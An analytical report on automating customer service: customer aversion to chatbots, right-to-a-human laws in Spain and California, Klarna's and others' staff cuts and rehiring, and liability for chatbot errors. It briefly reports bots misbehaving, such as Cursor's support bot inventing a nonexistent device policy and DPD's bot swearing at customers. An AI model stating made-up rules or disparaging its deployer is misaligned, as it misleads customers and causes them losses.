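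Surveys in which people say they would rather wait for a person are therefore weaker evidence that customers dislike automation than they seem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a bill on customer service chatbots, cites a company's survey of 594 consumers. In that survey, 81% said they would rather wait a minute or more for a person than start with an AI assistant immediately. With the success rates that Kagan and colleagues found, waiting is often quicker. About one respondent in eight said they would wait 11 minutes or more, which is much harder to justify by the time saved, but respondents did not actually have to wait.

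The committee also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI customer service could do everything a human agent could and made no mistakes. Customers had good reason to doubt this, because the voice model OpenAI released the following month failed most of Artificial Analysis's simulated support calls.

### Gatekeeper aversion

Kagan and colleagues then tested whether people avoid bots even when the bot is quicker. They paid 597 people to make 33 choices between waiting in a queue for a reliable agent and immediately starting a conversation that might fail and send them to a queue. Participants had to sit through three of their choices in real time, so a careless answer could mean a longer wait.

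If every stage lasts 20 seconds, the reliable agent takes 40 seconds including the queue. The bot takes 20 seconds, plus another 40 if it fails. A bot that succeeds half the time therefore also averages 40 seconds, and one that succeeds more often averages less. In every set of 11 choices, the bot's channel was quicker in five, slower in five and equal in one, so someone who cared only about time would have chosen it 5.5 times on average.

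The researchers used three versions to separate the possible reasons for avoiding it:

- **Two conversations, no risk.** Nobody mentioned bots, and the second channel always involved two conversations of known length. Participants chose it only about 4.4 times in 11, so they disliked being passed on even when it saved time.
- **Two conversations, with risk.** The second conversation now happened only if the first one failed. Participants chose this channel significantly less often.
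- **The same, with labels.** The researchers called the channels "live agent" and "chatbot". The labels made no measurable difference when conversations lasted about 20 seconds, but reduced use of the bot somewhat when they lasted about 40.

Kagan and colleagues call this reluctance to deal with an unreliable first stage "gatekeeper aversion". A human receptionist who could solve only half of callers' problems would provoke it too. In a preliminary test, 100 people showed no clear preference between a chatbot and a person as the first stage of otherwise identical processes, with 49 choosing the person.

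Gatekeeper aversion, the reluctance to start with a bot that may pass you on to a person, should shrink as bots pass fewer customers on. Companies can also reduce it cheaply. Telling participants the average total time in each channel raised use of the bot by up to 20 percentage points when waits were longer. When waits were short, more participants chose the bot if it told them when it couldn't help instead of always offering an answer. In a simulation based on these results, giving customers a better place in the queue after the bot couldn't help them cut staffing costs by 11.5% to 14.7%. Adding the other two changes raised the saving to as much as 19.7%.

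The experiments leave out much of what makes people want to reach a person. Waits averaged less than a minute and a half, and participants had no disputed bill. When research assistants played the human agents over a live chat, use of the bot fell a little further, so tests that rely on labels alone probably understate how much people prefer a human. Participants mostly clicked on prompts and did not talk to a language model.

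### Dislike of the machine

The strongest evidence that people dislike machines as such comes from sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from a bot or a person. When customers weren't told it was a bot, it sold as much as experienced staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. Telling them at the start of the call cut purchases by 79.7%, which would leave the bot selling roughly as much as a beginner. Customers who knew it was a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though its abilities were the same. The effect was smaller when the bot identified itself later in the call or when the customer had used AI before.

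Evidence from sales calls overstates how much call centre customers will resist bots. People who didn't ask for a call are looking for a reason to hang up, and learning that the caller is a bot gives them one. But people who ring their bank to cancel a lost card would be worse off if they hung up on a bot that could do it.

Customers also rate service from bots lower than service from people, even when the bots perform as well, according to the University of Alberta's *Service bots turn off customers* (2023). Noah Castelo's team randomly assigned people to deal with a bot or a person in settings such as coffee shops, hotel bookings and phone companies. In some cases the researchers told people that the bot was human, and what people believed affected their ratings. In one experiment, the bot was much faster than a person, and its speed overcame the bias.

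Kagan and colleagues report Castelo's explanation that customers see bots as a way for companies to cut costs at customers' expense. In the survey the California committee cites, 57% gave saving money or eliminating jobs as the main reason companies use AI assistants. That belief is broadly correct, and a more capable model would not change it. Customers might mind less if they also benefited, through faster answers or lower prices.

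The Alibaba trial gives the best comparison between human agents and a language model. Customers gave low ratings to chats that the system finished alone, although these were much shorter than human agents' chats and apparently solved the problem as often, so wasted time can't explain the ratings. Customers may have missed a human agent's sympathy or readiness to bend a rule. The few who left a rating may also have been the most annoyed.

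Customers do not necessarily respond better to a bot that sounds more human. *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (American Marketing Association, 2021) describes experiments in which people judged a company more harshly when a humanlike bot failed them than when an obviously mechanical one did, because they had expected more of the humanlike bot. When the bot solved the problem, its style made no difference. Telling angry customers in advance not to expect too much softened their reaction. A fluent LLM support agent raises expectations further, so a company may lose more goodwill each time it fails.

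Together, these studies suggest that people avoid bots mainly because they expect delay and failure, and that most of this avoidance should disappear as bots improve. The lower ratings may last longer. That would hurt companies that compete on service, but it would not stop a company from automating if its customers complain but keep using the bot.

### Which rules are in force

Lawmakers have not waited to find out. The table gives the position on 5 December 2026.

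| Rule | Status | Effect on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | In force since 28 December 2025. Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt. | Bans automation as the only channel, and slows it by setting a time limit for reaching a person. |
| California's AB 1609 | Signed on 28 September 2026. Starts on 1 January 2027. | Requires an exit to a person, and disclosure. |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duty | Adopted in 2024, to apply from 2 August 2026. | Requires only that people know they are dealing with AI. |
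| Keep Call Centers in America Act | A bill in the US Senate, not law. | Would require disclosure and an exit to an agent in the United States. |
| Illinois HB3653 | A bill. | Would require the option of a person at the start of a call or chat. |
| Texas House Bill 914 | A bill. | Would require disclosure. |

None of these rules forbids a company to automate a task. Spain's law comes closest, but its preamble expressly allows companies to use AI. BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), the text in Spain's official gazette, bans answering machines and similar systems as the only way to reach a company. Customers must be able to ask a bot for a person at any point, and companies must answer 95% of these requests within three minutes on average. Customers who are unhappy with that person can ask for a supervisor, and the company may not cut callers off because they have waited too long.

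Spain's customer service law covers providers of basic services such as energy and water, and other companies above a certain size, but industry-specific rules take priority, according to Cuatrecasas' *Publicación de la Ley de Servicios de Atención a la Clientela* (2025). Companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt, according to KPMG (2026). They will also have to pay for an annual audit of their service figures and publish it.

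California's law is looser. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the final text, which applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. During business hours, they must make a "good faith effort" to connect a customer who asks for a person within 15 minutes, or to offer an appointment within one business day. They may not present a chatbot as human, and they must disclose that it is a chatbot if a reasonable customer could be misled. The law exempts hospitals and credit reporting agencies, among others, and does not cover email, web forms or services with a free version.

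Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. If every customer who failed to reach a person counted as a violation, 1,000 such customers could cost a company almost $10 million. But a company can defend itself by showing that it used commercially reasonable standards designed to comply, so fines on that scale seem unlikely for companies that try to follow the law.

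American federal efforts have produced much less. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a critical but non-binding report on banks' chatbots. President Biden promised in August 2024 to tackle "doom loops" of menus and recordings. Two senators later introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require agents to disclose their location or that they were AI. In June 2026 the California committee described the federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

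### What a right to a person costs

Supporters of these laws point out that bots save companies money but take up customers' time. The California committee wrote of chatbots that "everybody hates them". According to the California Assembly's more careful analysis, bots can be useful, but endless loops do the most harm to people with urgent or sensitive problems, such as disputed debts and healthcare. The labour unions behind the bill gave the example of someone who can't get through to a pharmacist. The unions also have an interest in the outcome, since a law that guarantees human service protects human agents' jobs.

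Opponents objected most strongly to the time limits. The first draft of the bill allowed companies five minutes to connect a customer to a person and ten minutes of total waiting. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) called the requirements too rigid and said they had enforcement gaps. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of businesses, objected that the draft covered free services and seemed to require a phone line. InternetWorks, another opponent, argued that one set of rules could not suit a free app, a paid subscription and an online marketplace. The legislature conceded many of these points. The final law allows 15 minutes to reach a person and up to an hour of waiting after that, excludes services with a free version and lets companies without a phone line continue without one.

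The cost of a time limit depends on how many people a company must keep ready. Imagine a centre that receives 1,000 calls an hour at 190 seconds each, which is enough work to keep about 53 agents continuously busy. According to Erlang C, the standard formula for staffing call centres, it needs 56 agents to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. If a machine takes over nine calls in ten, the remaining 100 calls are enough work for 5.3 agents, but the centre needs 8 to meet the same limit, because a small team has less room to absorb a sudden rush. Its staff falls by 86% instead of 90%. (The formula assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up.)

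Spain's limit would therefore barely slow a large company that automates most of its calls. It would have more effect on a smaller company covered by the law, or on one that hoped to close its human line. California's limit is even easier to meet, because a company that offers appointments can call people back when its agents are less busy. A commenter on Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) expected companies to book the call for the next day and then claim that the customer hadn't picked up.

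That objection points to a weakness in both laws, which cover how quickly a customer reaches a person but not whether that person can solve the problem. A company could comply by having agents answer quickly, even if they had no authority to give refunds. The laws also apply however well a bot works, so a company whose system resolves nearly everything must still keep people available to answer calls.

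How much these laws slow automation depends on how many customers choose to speak to a person. If people mostly dislike wasted time, the share who leave automated systems for an operator (about 13% in Britain in 2022) should fall as the systems improve, and the laws will cost companies less each year. But if many customers ask for a person before the bot has said anything, even just to check a balance, the laws will protect many jobs.

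More such laws are likely, because they are popular. The California Assembly approved the final version of AB 1609 58 to 18, and its author, Rick Chavez Zbur, called it probably his most popular bill of the session. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are already building transfers to a person into their AI products. Zendesk also no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which gives it a reason to find out why customers give up on its bot.

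## Companies that cut staff for AI and hired again

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia each cut human agents because of AI, or planned to, and then decided they needed people after all. No law like Spain's or California's required them to reverse course. These reversals don't prove that AI can't do the job, though commentators often cite them as proof. Survey figures suggest that most companies that cut human agents because of AI have not hired again.

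### Klarna's claims

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later or in instalments, stopped hiring in October 2023. On 27 February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and expected it to improve profit by $40 million (Fortune, 2024).

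The 700 is an estimate of workload, but people have often mistaken it for a number of dismissals. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, the chief executive, said that outside suppliers employed all of Klarna's human agents, and that the average number it needed had fallen from about 3,000 to a little more than 2,000. Klarna had dismissed about 800 of its own employees in 2022, none of them in customer service, because investors' mood had changed. TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* put the 2022 figure at 700, which probably added to the confusion. Customer Experience Dive (2025), a trade publication, later wrote that Klarna had laid off customer service representatives. Some of the suppliers' staff may well have lost their jobs, but a supplier can also move people to another client, and Klarna's figures don't show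 which happened.

If 700 agents had shared 2.3 million chats, each would have handled about 3,300 a month, or one every three minutes over 160 working hours. They could have done this only if the chats were short or they handled several at once, so the assistant was presumably taking the simplest questions. The staffing figures also suggest this. The assistant took two-thirds of chats but replaced only 23% of the 3,000 agents, because the remaining chats were harder and some agents may have been answering calls and emails.

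Siemiatkowski calculated the $40 million by subtracting what Klarna now expected to pay its suppliers that year from what it had budgeted, so a generous budget would have made the saving look larger. But Klarna later claimed a similar figure in its filing for a stock market listing, which put the assistant's savings in 2024 at $39 million. The Information, a technology news site, called that "pitifully small" for a company that talked so much about AI.

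Fintech Takes, a newsletter about financial technology, found another reason for doubt in the same filing. Klarna's customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Costs fell by $47 million in 2023, before Klarna launched the assistant, and by $37 million in 2024, the year it launched. The 2023 fall shows that Klarna could cut these costs quickly without an LLM support agent. The assistant's $39 million could still account for the whole of the 2024 fall if whatever lowered costs in 2023 had stopped lowering them further.

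### Klarna's reversal

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in organising its customer service and had ended up with "lower quality". He said customers must always be able to reach a person, and that Klarna was recruiting. Gizmodo's *Klarna Hiring Back Human Help After Going All-In on AI* called this a "human hiring spree".

*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that Klarna had so far hired two freelance agents. Klarna was also testing a scheme in which people anywhere in Sweden could choose their own hours, as Uber drivers do. A spokesperson said the company would still not replace other employees who left and was "very much still AI-first". Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News a year earlier that customers should keep the option of reaching a person. The scheme may have grown since, but when Klarna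 announced its reversal, it had restored less than 0.3% of the 700 agents' worth of work.

It is hard to tell how bad the service had been. Klarna said customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and in its first-quarter 2025 report it claimed satisfaction had not dropped. Kate Leggett of the research firm Forrester told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't deal with complicated questions. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it in 2024, found that it made nothing up but mostly recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person. These accounts could all be true if most people who rated a chat had asked something simple, because the average score could then stay level while service got much worse for the minority with harder problems, such as a disputed payment.

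Klarna kept increasing its use of AI after the reversal. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 agents in February 2024, more than 800 in its listing filing and 853 in November 2025, when it also claimed $60 million in savings. The growth may come more from new customers than from new abilities. In May 2025 a spokesperson said the assistant had handled two-thirds of enquiries since its launch, the same share as in its first month, and the number of active users rose 32% in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

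Over the same year, Klarna's quarterly customer service and operations costs rose 19%, from $42 million to $50 million, but fell about 10% per active user. The extra money may have paid for human agents, but the figure also includes costs other than support. Leggett also wondered whether Klarna had presented its savings with its September 2025 stock market listing in mind.

Klarna's 2026 statements don't suggest a retreat from AI. In February Siemiatkowski said he expected the company to shrink without layoffs from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 (Fortune, 2026). About 20% of employees leave each year, so Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced none of them, and his forecast leaves room for a good deal of hiring. In its results that month, Klarna credited AI for growth in revenue per employee and reported that headcount had fallen 49% since the end of 2022.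 It again mentioned "AI-enabled productivity gains" in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Release* (2026), and in November Klarna (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue had grown 12%.

Suppliers employed the human agents, so the fall in headcount is not evidence about customer service, though people often use it that way. The employees who left and were not replaced did other work. Siemiatkowski had persuaded those who stayed to accept the change by promising them part of the savings as faster pay rises, according to Fortune (2024).

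### The Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest lender, announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. These were half of a round of 90 job cuts, according to *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts* (Campbell, 2025). The bank's reason was that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

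The staff's union, the Finance Sector Union, disputed this. It said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. It accused the bank of hiding its call figures and took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

On 21 August the bank withdrew the cuts. A spokesperson told HRD (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*) that the bank had not considered everything relevant to its decision and that the error "meant the roles were not redundant". The bank apologised and let the 45 people choose between keeping their jobs, moving within the bank and leaving.

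Both sides could have been right about the calls, since the bot could have taken 2,000 a week while the total rose for other reasons. But even the bank's own figure looks far too small to justify the cut. At the typical 190 seconds each, 2,000 calls take about 106 hours. If an agent spends 25 hours a week on calls (an assumed but reasonable figure), that is the work of about four people, or 13 if each call lasts ten minutes. To keep 45 people busy, the calls would have had to last 34 minutes each. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later, and some of the 45 may have done other work.

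The union challenged the cuts while the staff were still at the bank. A company with no union to question its figures might have let the 45 go, put up with longer queues and hired replacements a few months later. Or it might never have replaced them, and the public would have had no reason to doubt that the bot had done their work. The union has an interest in presenting the outcome as a victory. Its national secretary, Julia Angrisano, told The Nightly (*Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*) that the bank had used AI as a cover for cutting secure jobs. If she is right, the case is hardly evidence about voice bots.

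### Salesforce's 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce, an American company that sells customer management software, made a much larger cut and has not announced a reversal. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, reduced support staff by 44%, from 9,000 to about 5,000. ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support* quotes him as saying that AI agents had held about 1.5 million conversations with customers, and human staff about as many. Satisfaction scores for the two were nearly identical, according to Mitchell's *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (2025).

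In early 2025 Salesforce put Agentforce, the AI product it sells to other companies, on its help site. The company said in 2026 that the system had handled 2.6 million conversations within a few months and resolved 63% of them. It also said that over the following year it had moved hundreds of support engineers into growing parts of the business, such as contract renewals, and left other vacancies unfilled.

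Of the well-known cases, this comes closest to a clear success, since the system took on about half of the conversations and Salesforce was still leaving support jobs empty a year later. But the two accounts are hard to reconcile. Moving hundreds of people explains only a small part of the 4,000 jobs cut. At 20% annual turnover, which is typical for a call centre, a team of 9,000 would lose about 1,200 people in eight months if none were replaced. The rest must have left in some other way, or the cuts must have begun before the system was on the help site.

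Salesforce's staff cut also looks too close to the share of conversations its AI handled. The AI took half of conversations, and support staff fell by 44%. Klarna's assistant took two-thirds of chats but replaced only 23% of agents, even though questions about a late payment are probably easier than the technical problems of Salesforce's customers. Some of the 4,000 Salesforce jobs might have gone without AI, and the company has a commercial reason to credit its own product.

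### How often companies cut and rehire

Famous cases don't show what is typical. CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* contrasts the 2,000 contact centre jobs that the broadcaster Sky cut in 2025 with what most companies say they are doing. The best recent figures come from a Gartner survey of 275 customer service leaders, which *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reported in November. Of these leaders, 21% said their organisations had reduced human agents because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. Seven per cent had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to do so within the next 18 months.

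If every organisation counts equally, these cuts removed 0.21 × 16.7%, or about 3.5%, of the human agents across the whole group. At 20% turnover a year, about 28% of agents would leave in 18 months anyway, so the AI cuts were equal to about an eighth of ordinary departures. The result depends on how large the organisations that cut are, which Gibson doesn't report:

| Size of the organisations that cut, compared with the others | Fall in human agents across the group |
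|---|---|
| Half as large | 2.0% |
| The same | 3.5% |
| Twice as large | 5.8% |

In Gartner's survey, 7% of organisations had rehired and 21% had cut staff, or about one rehiring for every three that cut. The true ratio may be lower, because some of the 7% may have rehired after cuts that had nothing to do with AI. The percentages represent only about 19 and 58 organisations. Even if Gartner's sample was random, the 7% could easily be 4% or 10%, and the 21% could be 16% or 26%.

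The answers also depend on what the survey asks. In Gartner's previous survey, of 321 leaders in autumn 2025, 20% said they had reduced agent staffing because of AI (Gartner, 2026). Yet 63% in the same survey were gradually shrinking their front-line workforce by not replacing people who left, as Gartner (2026) reported separately. Some of them may have had reasons other than AI, or may not have counted unfilled vacancies as a reduction. A company like Klarna, which buys its agents' time from suppliers, could truthfully answer that it had cut no agents of its own.

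The hiring freezes that 45% of leaders reported in the 2026 survey need the same caution. If all of these leaders had gone a year without replacing human agents who left, normal turnover would have reduced the number of agents across the group by about 9%, well above the 3.5% attributed to AI. So the freezes must have been partial or recent, or the leaders must not have counted the reduction as a cut due to AI.

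The share of organisations that had cut agents hardly changed between the two surveys, although the best models improved greatly in that time. The surveys covered different people, and the 18 months covered by the second overlapped with the period of the first, so they could have missed a small rise. Still, if managers cut staff as soon as a better model came out, the share should have risen by more than one point. The near-flat share fits the view that organisations change slowly better than the view that only weak technology held them back.

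#### Gartner's forecast

In February 2026 Gartner predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people for similar work under different job titles. Half of the 21% in the later survey is 10.5%, and 7% had already rehired, so another 3.5% would have to do so, or about a third of those planning to. On these figures the forecast could easily come true, although some of the planned rehiring would fall in 2028.

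Gartner's forecast could come true even if companies restored few of the jobs they cut. A company that cut 100 agents and rehired five would count, and so might one that only started replacing leavers again. With a fifth of agents leaving every year, a company has to keep hiring just to stay at its smaller size. Measuring a reversal would require knowing how many of the jobs came back, and neither the forecast nor the survey figures include that number.

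Gartner (2025) also predicted that half of the organisations expecting major AI-driven cuts will abandon their plans by 2027. The Commonwealth Bank would fit this forecast better than the one about rehiring, because it withdrew the cuts before the staff left.

### Weak AI or hasty managers

The simplest explanation for rehiring is that the AI failed. Gizmodo wrote that Klarna's assistant was doing the work of 700 "really bad agents". Emily Potosky, a Gartner analyst, said in February 2026 that AI was not mature enough to replace human agents' expertise, empathy and judgement. Siemiatkowski's admission about quality supports this explanation, as does the assistant's apparent failure to increase the share of enquiries it handled after the first month.

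The other explanation is that managers cut staff before measuring what the AI could do. Kathy Ross, another Gartner analyst, describes a "cut fast, rehire later" trap, in which companies cut staff based on what they expect AI to deliver. iTnews Asia's *Half of firms that cut customer service staff due to AI* argues that companies often cut staff to pay for AI before it had succeeded at anything. Ivanova cites an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives in which 64% said that fear of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefit. The Commonwealth Bank's case fits this explanation well, since the bank admitted that its assessment was wrong and its own call figure fell far short of justifying the cut.

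A company that rehires because its AI failed should then use less of it, while one that rehires because it cut staff too early should keep the AI and add back some people. Klarna kept its AI and added back some people, and its assistant's workload was still growing six months after the reversal. This is only one case, though, and Klarna had told investors so much about AI that giving it up would have been embarrassing.

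Poor management and weak AI also overlap as explanations, because a manager who cuts staff without measuring the AI's performance won't need to rehire if the AI turns out to be good enough. Every true reversal therefore implies that the system did less than somebody expected, but not how much less. Blaming managers also suits the companies that sell AI, and firms like Gartner that sell advice on when to cut, because it turns any failure into a reason for better planning.

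Reversals also count against the idea that organisations always move slowly. Klarna handed two-thirds of its chats to a new system within a month, and Salesforce handed over about half of its conversations within months. Both were technology companies with unusually little to reorganise. Klarna's human agents came from suppliers, so it could use fewer of them without making anyone redundant. An old insurer with its own call centre and several generations of software would probably find it harder both to cut staff and to hire again.

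#### Which cases people hear about

The press is more likely to report an embarrassing reversal than a system that keeps working. Suppose 30 companies cut agents because of AI and ten of them later rehire, the highest share consistent with Gartner's figures. If journalists cover all ten reversals but only two of the 20 cuts that last, reversals will make up 83% of the coverage but only a third of the cases.

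Klarna and Salesforce both announced their successes, and both had something to sell, shares in Klarna's case and software in Salesforce's. The least publicised successes are probably at companies that leave vacancies unfilled, because they have no dismissals to announce or reverse. Some reversals must also go unreported, since a company that rehires under a new job title, as Gartner expects many to do, has little reason to tell anyone.

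## Who is liable for what a chatbot tells a customer

Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank could reverse their staffing decisions, but a company can't take back what its bot has already told a customer. If the customer acted on wrong advice, either the customer or the company has to bear the loss. A company that expects to pay might keep its human agents even where a bot is cheaper and makes no more mistakes, so liability could be one of the legal obstacles that Kapoor and colleagues say hold AI back. Courts and regulators have mostly treated a bot's mistake as the company's own, though the best-known award was less than a thousand dollars. In the United States, companies face far larger claims under laws on recording and placing calls, which apply even when the bot makes no mistakes.

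### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers to people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the site, which ruled out applications after the trip.

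Moffatt also phoned Air Canada that day, and a human agent put the reduced fare at about $380 each way (the amounts in this case are in Canadian dollars). The evidence did not show whether the agent mentioned applying afterwards. Moffatt bought a ticket out for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket back for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the reduction on 17 November. After months of emails, an Air Canada employee admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the bot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt said they did not accept.

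Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case from documents without a hearing. Moffatt had not named a legal ground, so Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. **Duty of care.** Air Canada owed Moffatt one because it was selling a service to a customer.
2. **An untrue or misleading statement.** The chatbot's advice contradicted the airline's actual policy.
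3. **Negligence.** Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It argued that the right answer was elsewhere on the site, but it could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other.
4. **Reasonable reliance.** Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong.
5. **Loss.** Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

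Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers considered the chatbot part of the website and the airline responsible for everything on it. Air Canada relied on its contract terms too, but never gave the tribunal a copy of them.

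Rivers worked out what the two flights would have cost at the bereavement rate, including taxes, and awarded the difference of $650.88. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. (Rivers made two $10 slips in the arithmetic. The decision's own figures give damages of $670.88.)

Lawyers still use the Air Canada case as a reference point for AI. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, October 2026) starts from it to discuss the position of companies in South Africa. But Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The bot was probably scripted, which would mean that a person, not an AI model, wrote the wrong answer.

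The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it leaves companies ways to defend themselves. Rivers asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so a company that tests its bot thoroughly could argue that a rare mistake was not negligent. A company that submits its contract as evidence might also do better than Air Canada did.

Rivers did not decide whether a chatbot can make a binding promise. Suppose a bot promises a customer $5,000 and the customer does not act on the promise. Under the test Rivers applied, the customer would get nothing because they lost nothing. If the promise counts as the company's own, the company would owe the customer $5,000.

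### Later rulings and official guidance

In January 2026 the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a man's claim over an AI app's promise of compensation. He had asked the general-purpose app about university admissions in June 2025, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it repeated the error, promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong, and suggested he sue in that court. He sued for 9,999 yuan, according to City News Service. Sixth Tone reported that neither side appealed.

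The court held that an AI cannot form a legal intention, so its promise did not bind the developer. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, explains that Chinese courts treat generative AI as a service, so a claimant must prove the provider was at fault. A wrong answer alone is not enough, and clear warnings to users help the provider. The court also found no demonstrable harm and warned that stricter liability could hold back the industry, according to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*.

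The decisions in British Columbia and Hangzhou both depended on fault and loss, which explains their different outcomes. Moffatt had spent $1,640 relying on the chatbot's advice, while the Chinese user could not show that he had lost anything. Air Canada was also describing its own fares, whereas the app's developer had nothing to do with the university. The Hangzhou ruling is therefore of little help in judging a case where a shop's own bot misstates its returns policy.

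In Germany, the Regional Court of Munich went further on 9 June 2026 by holding Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, according to Heaton (2026) in *You can't blame the AI*. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this, much as Rivers had rejected Air Canada's argument about its other web page, and called the summaries Google's "own statements".

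The Munich case concerned a search engine, and the publishers were not its customers. But a company whose support bot misleads someone would be tempted to use the same defence, which now looks weaker in Germany. Heaton, a British technology consultant, cites the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who want the law to go as far for every AI agent. They argue that an agent acts for whoever deploys it, just as a hired writer would.

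Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another firm designed or supplied it. The regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may force it to compensate customers. It expects businesses to train and test the system, have an experienced person review its conversations regularly, and correct mistakes quickly, especially if many people use it. Its examples include a bot that ignores an extended returns policy when deciding on refunds.

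The review need not take much staff time. If a person spends three minutes on each of 2% of a million conversations a year (an invented share, since the CMA sets none), the work takes 1,000 hours. The human agents in the earlier invented centre spent 66,700 hours handling a million calls.

### Mistakes that never reached a court

Few embarrassing chatbot mistakes cost a customer enough to justify a lawsuit. In April 2025 users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One of them emailed support, and a bot that signed itself "Sam" replied that a security policy allowed only one device per subscription. No such policy existed. The reply spread on Reddit, and some users said they were cancelling. Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and blamed the logouts on a change to Cursor's login security. The company refunded the user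 who had emailed and began labelling AI-written support emails.

Cursor's bot was a language model that filled a gap with a plausible rule, the kind of error people usually have in mind when they cite *Moffatt*. Cursor seems to have lost some subscribers and paid almost nothing in compensation. The British courier firm DPD switched off part of its bot in 2024 after it swore at customers and called DPD the worst delivery company in the world. Virgin Money apologised in January 2025 because its bot had told off a customer for using the word "virgin". Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a reprint of a newspaper report, describes both incidents. No customer lost money in either case, so there was little to sue for.

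### The expected cost of a wrong answer

A company can estimate what its bot's errors will cost in claims:

expected liability per contact = error rate × share of errors that lead to a claim × average payout

It can then compare this with the saving from automation, which is $5 per contact throughout the table. All the table's figures are invented.

| Type of contact | Error rate | Share claimed | Average payout | Expected liability per contact |
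|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to an online shop | 3% | 1% | $100 | $0.03 |
| Question about an air fare | 3% | 2% | $650 | $0.39 |
| Fraud report to a bank | 1% | 20% | $3,000 | $6.00 |
| Question about health insurance cover | 0.5% | 5% | $50,000 | $12.50 |

The shop can ignore liability, and the airline nearly can, even with an average payout the size of Moffatt's. The company also pays for human agents' mistakes, so only the bot's extra errors add to its liability. If human agents misinform 2% of the same travellers, the extra liability falls from 39 cents to 13.

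The bank and the health insurer would lose money at these error rates, even though their bots make fewer mistakes. To break even, the bank's bot would need an error rate of about 0.8%, and the insurer's 0.2%. Better models can reach those levels, so this part of the obstacle shrinks as the technology improves.

Liability may also have little effect on how much a company automates overall. Suppose a bank gets a million contacts a year, of which 5% are fraud reports and the rest are as harmless as the shop's. After liability, it saves about $4.67 million if it automates all of them and about $4.72 million if it leaves fraud reports to people. The bank therefore has a reason to keep human agents on its fraud line, but it still automates 95% of contacts.

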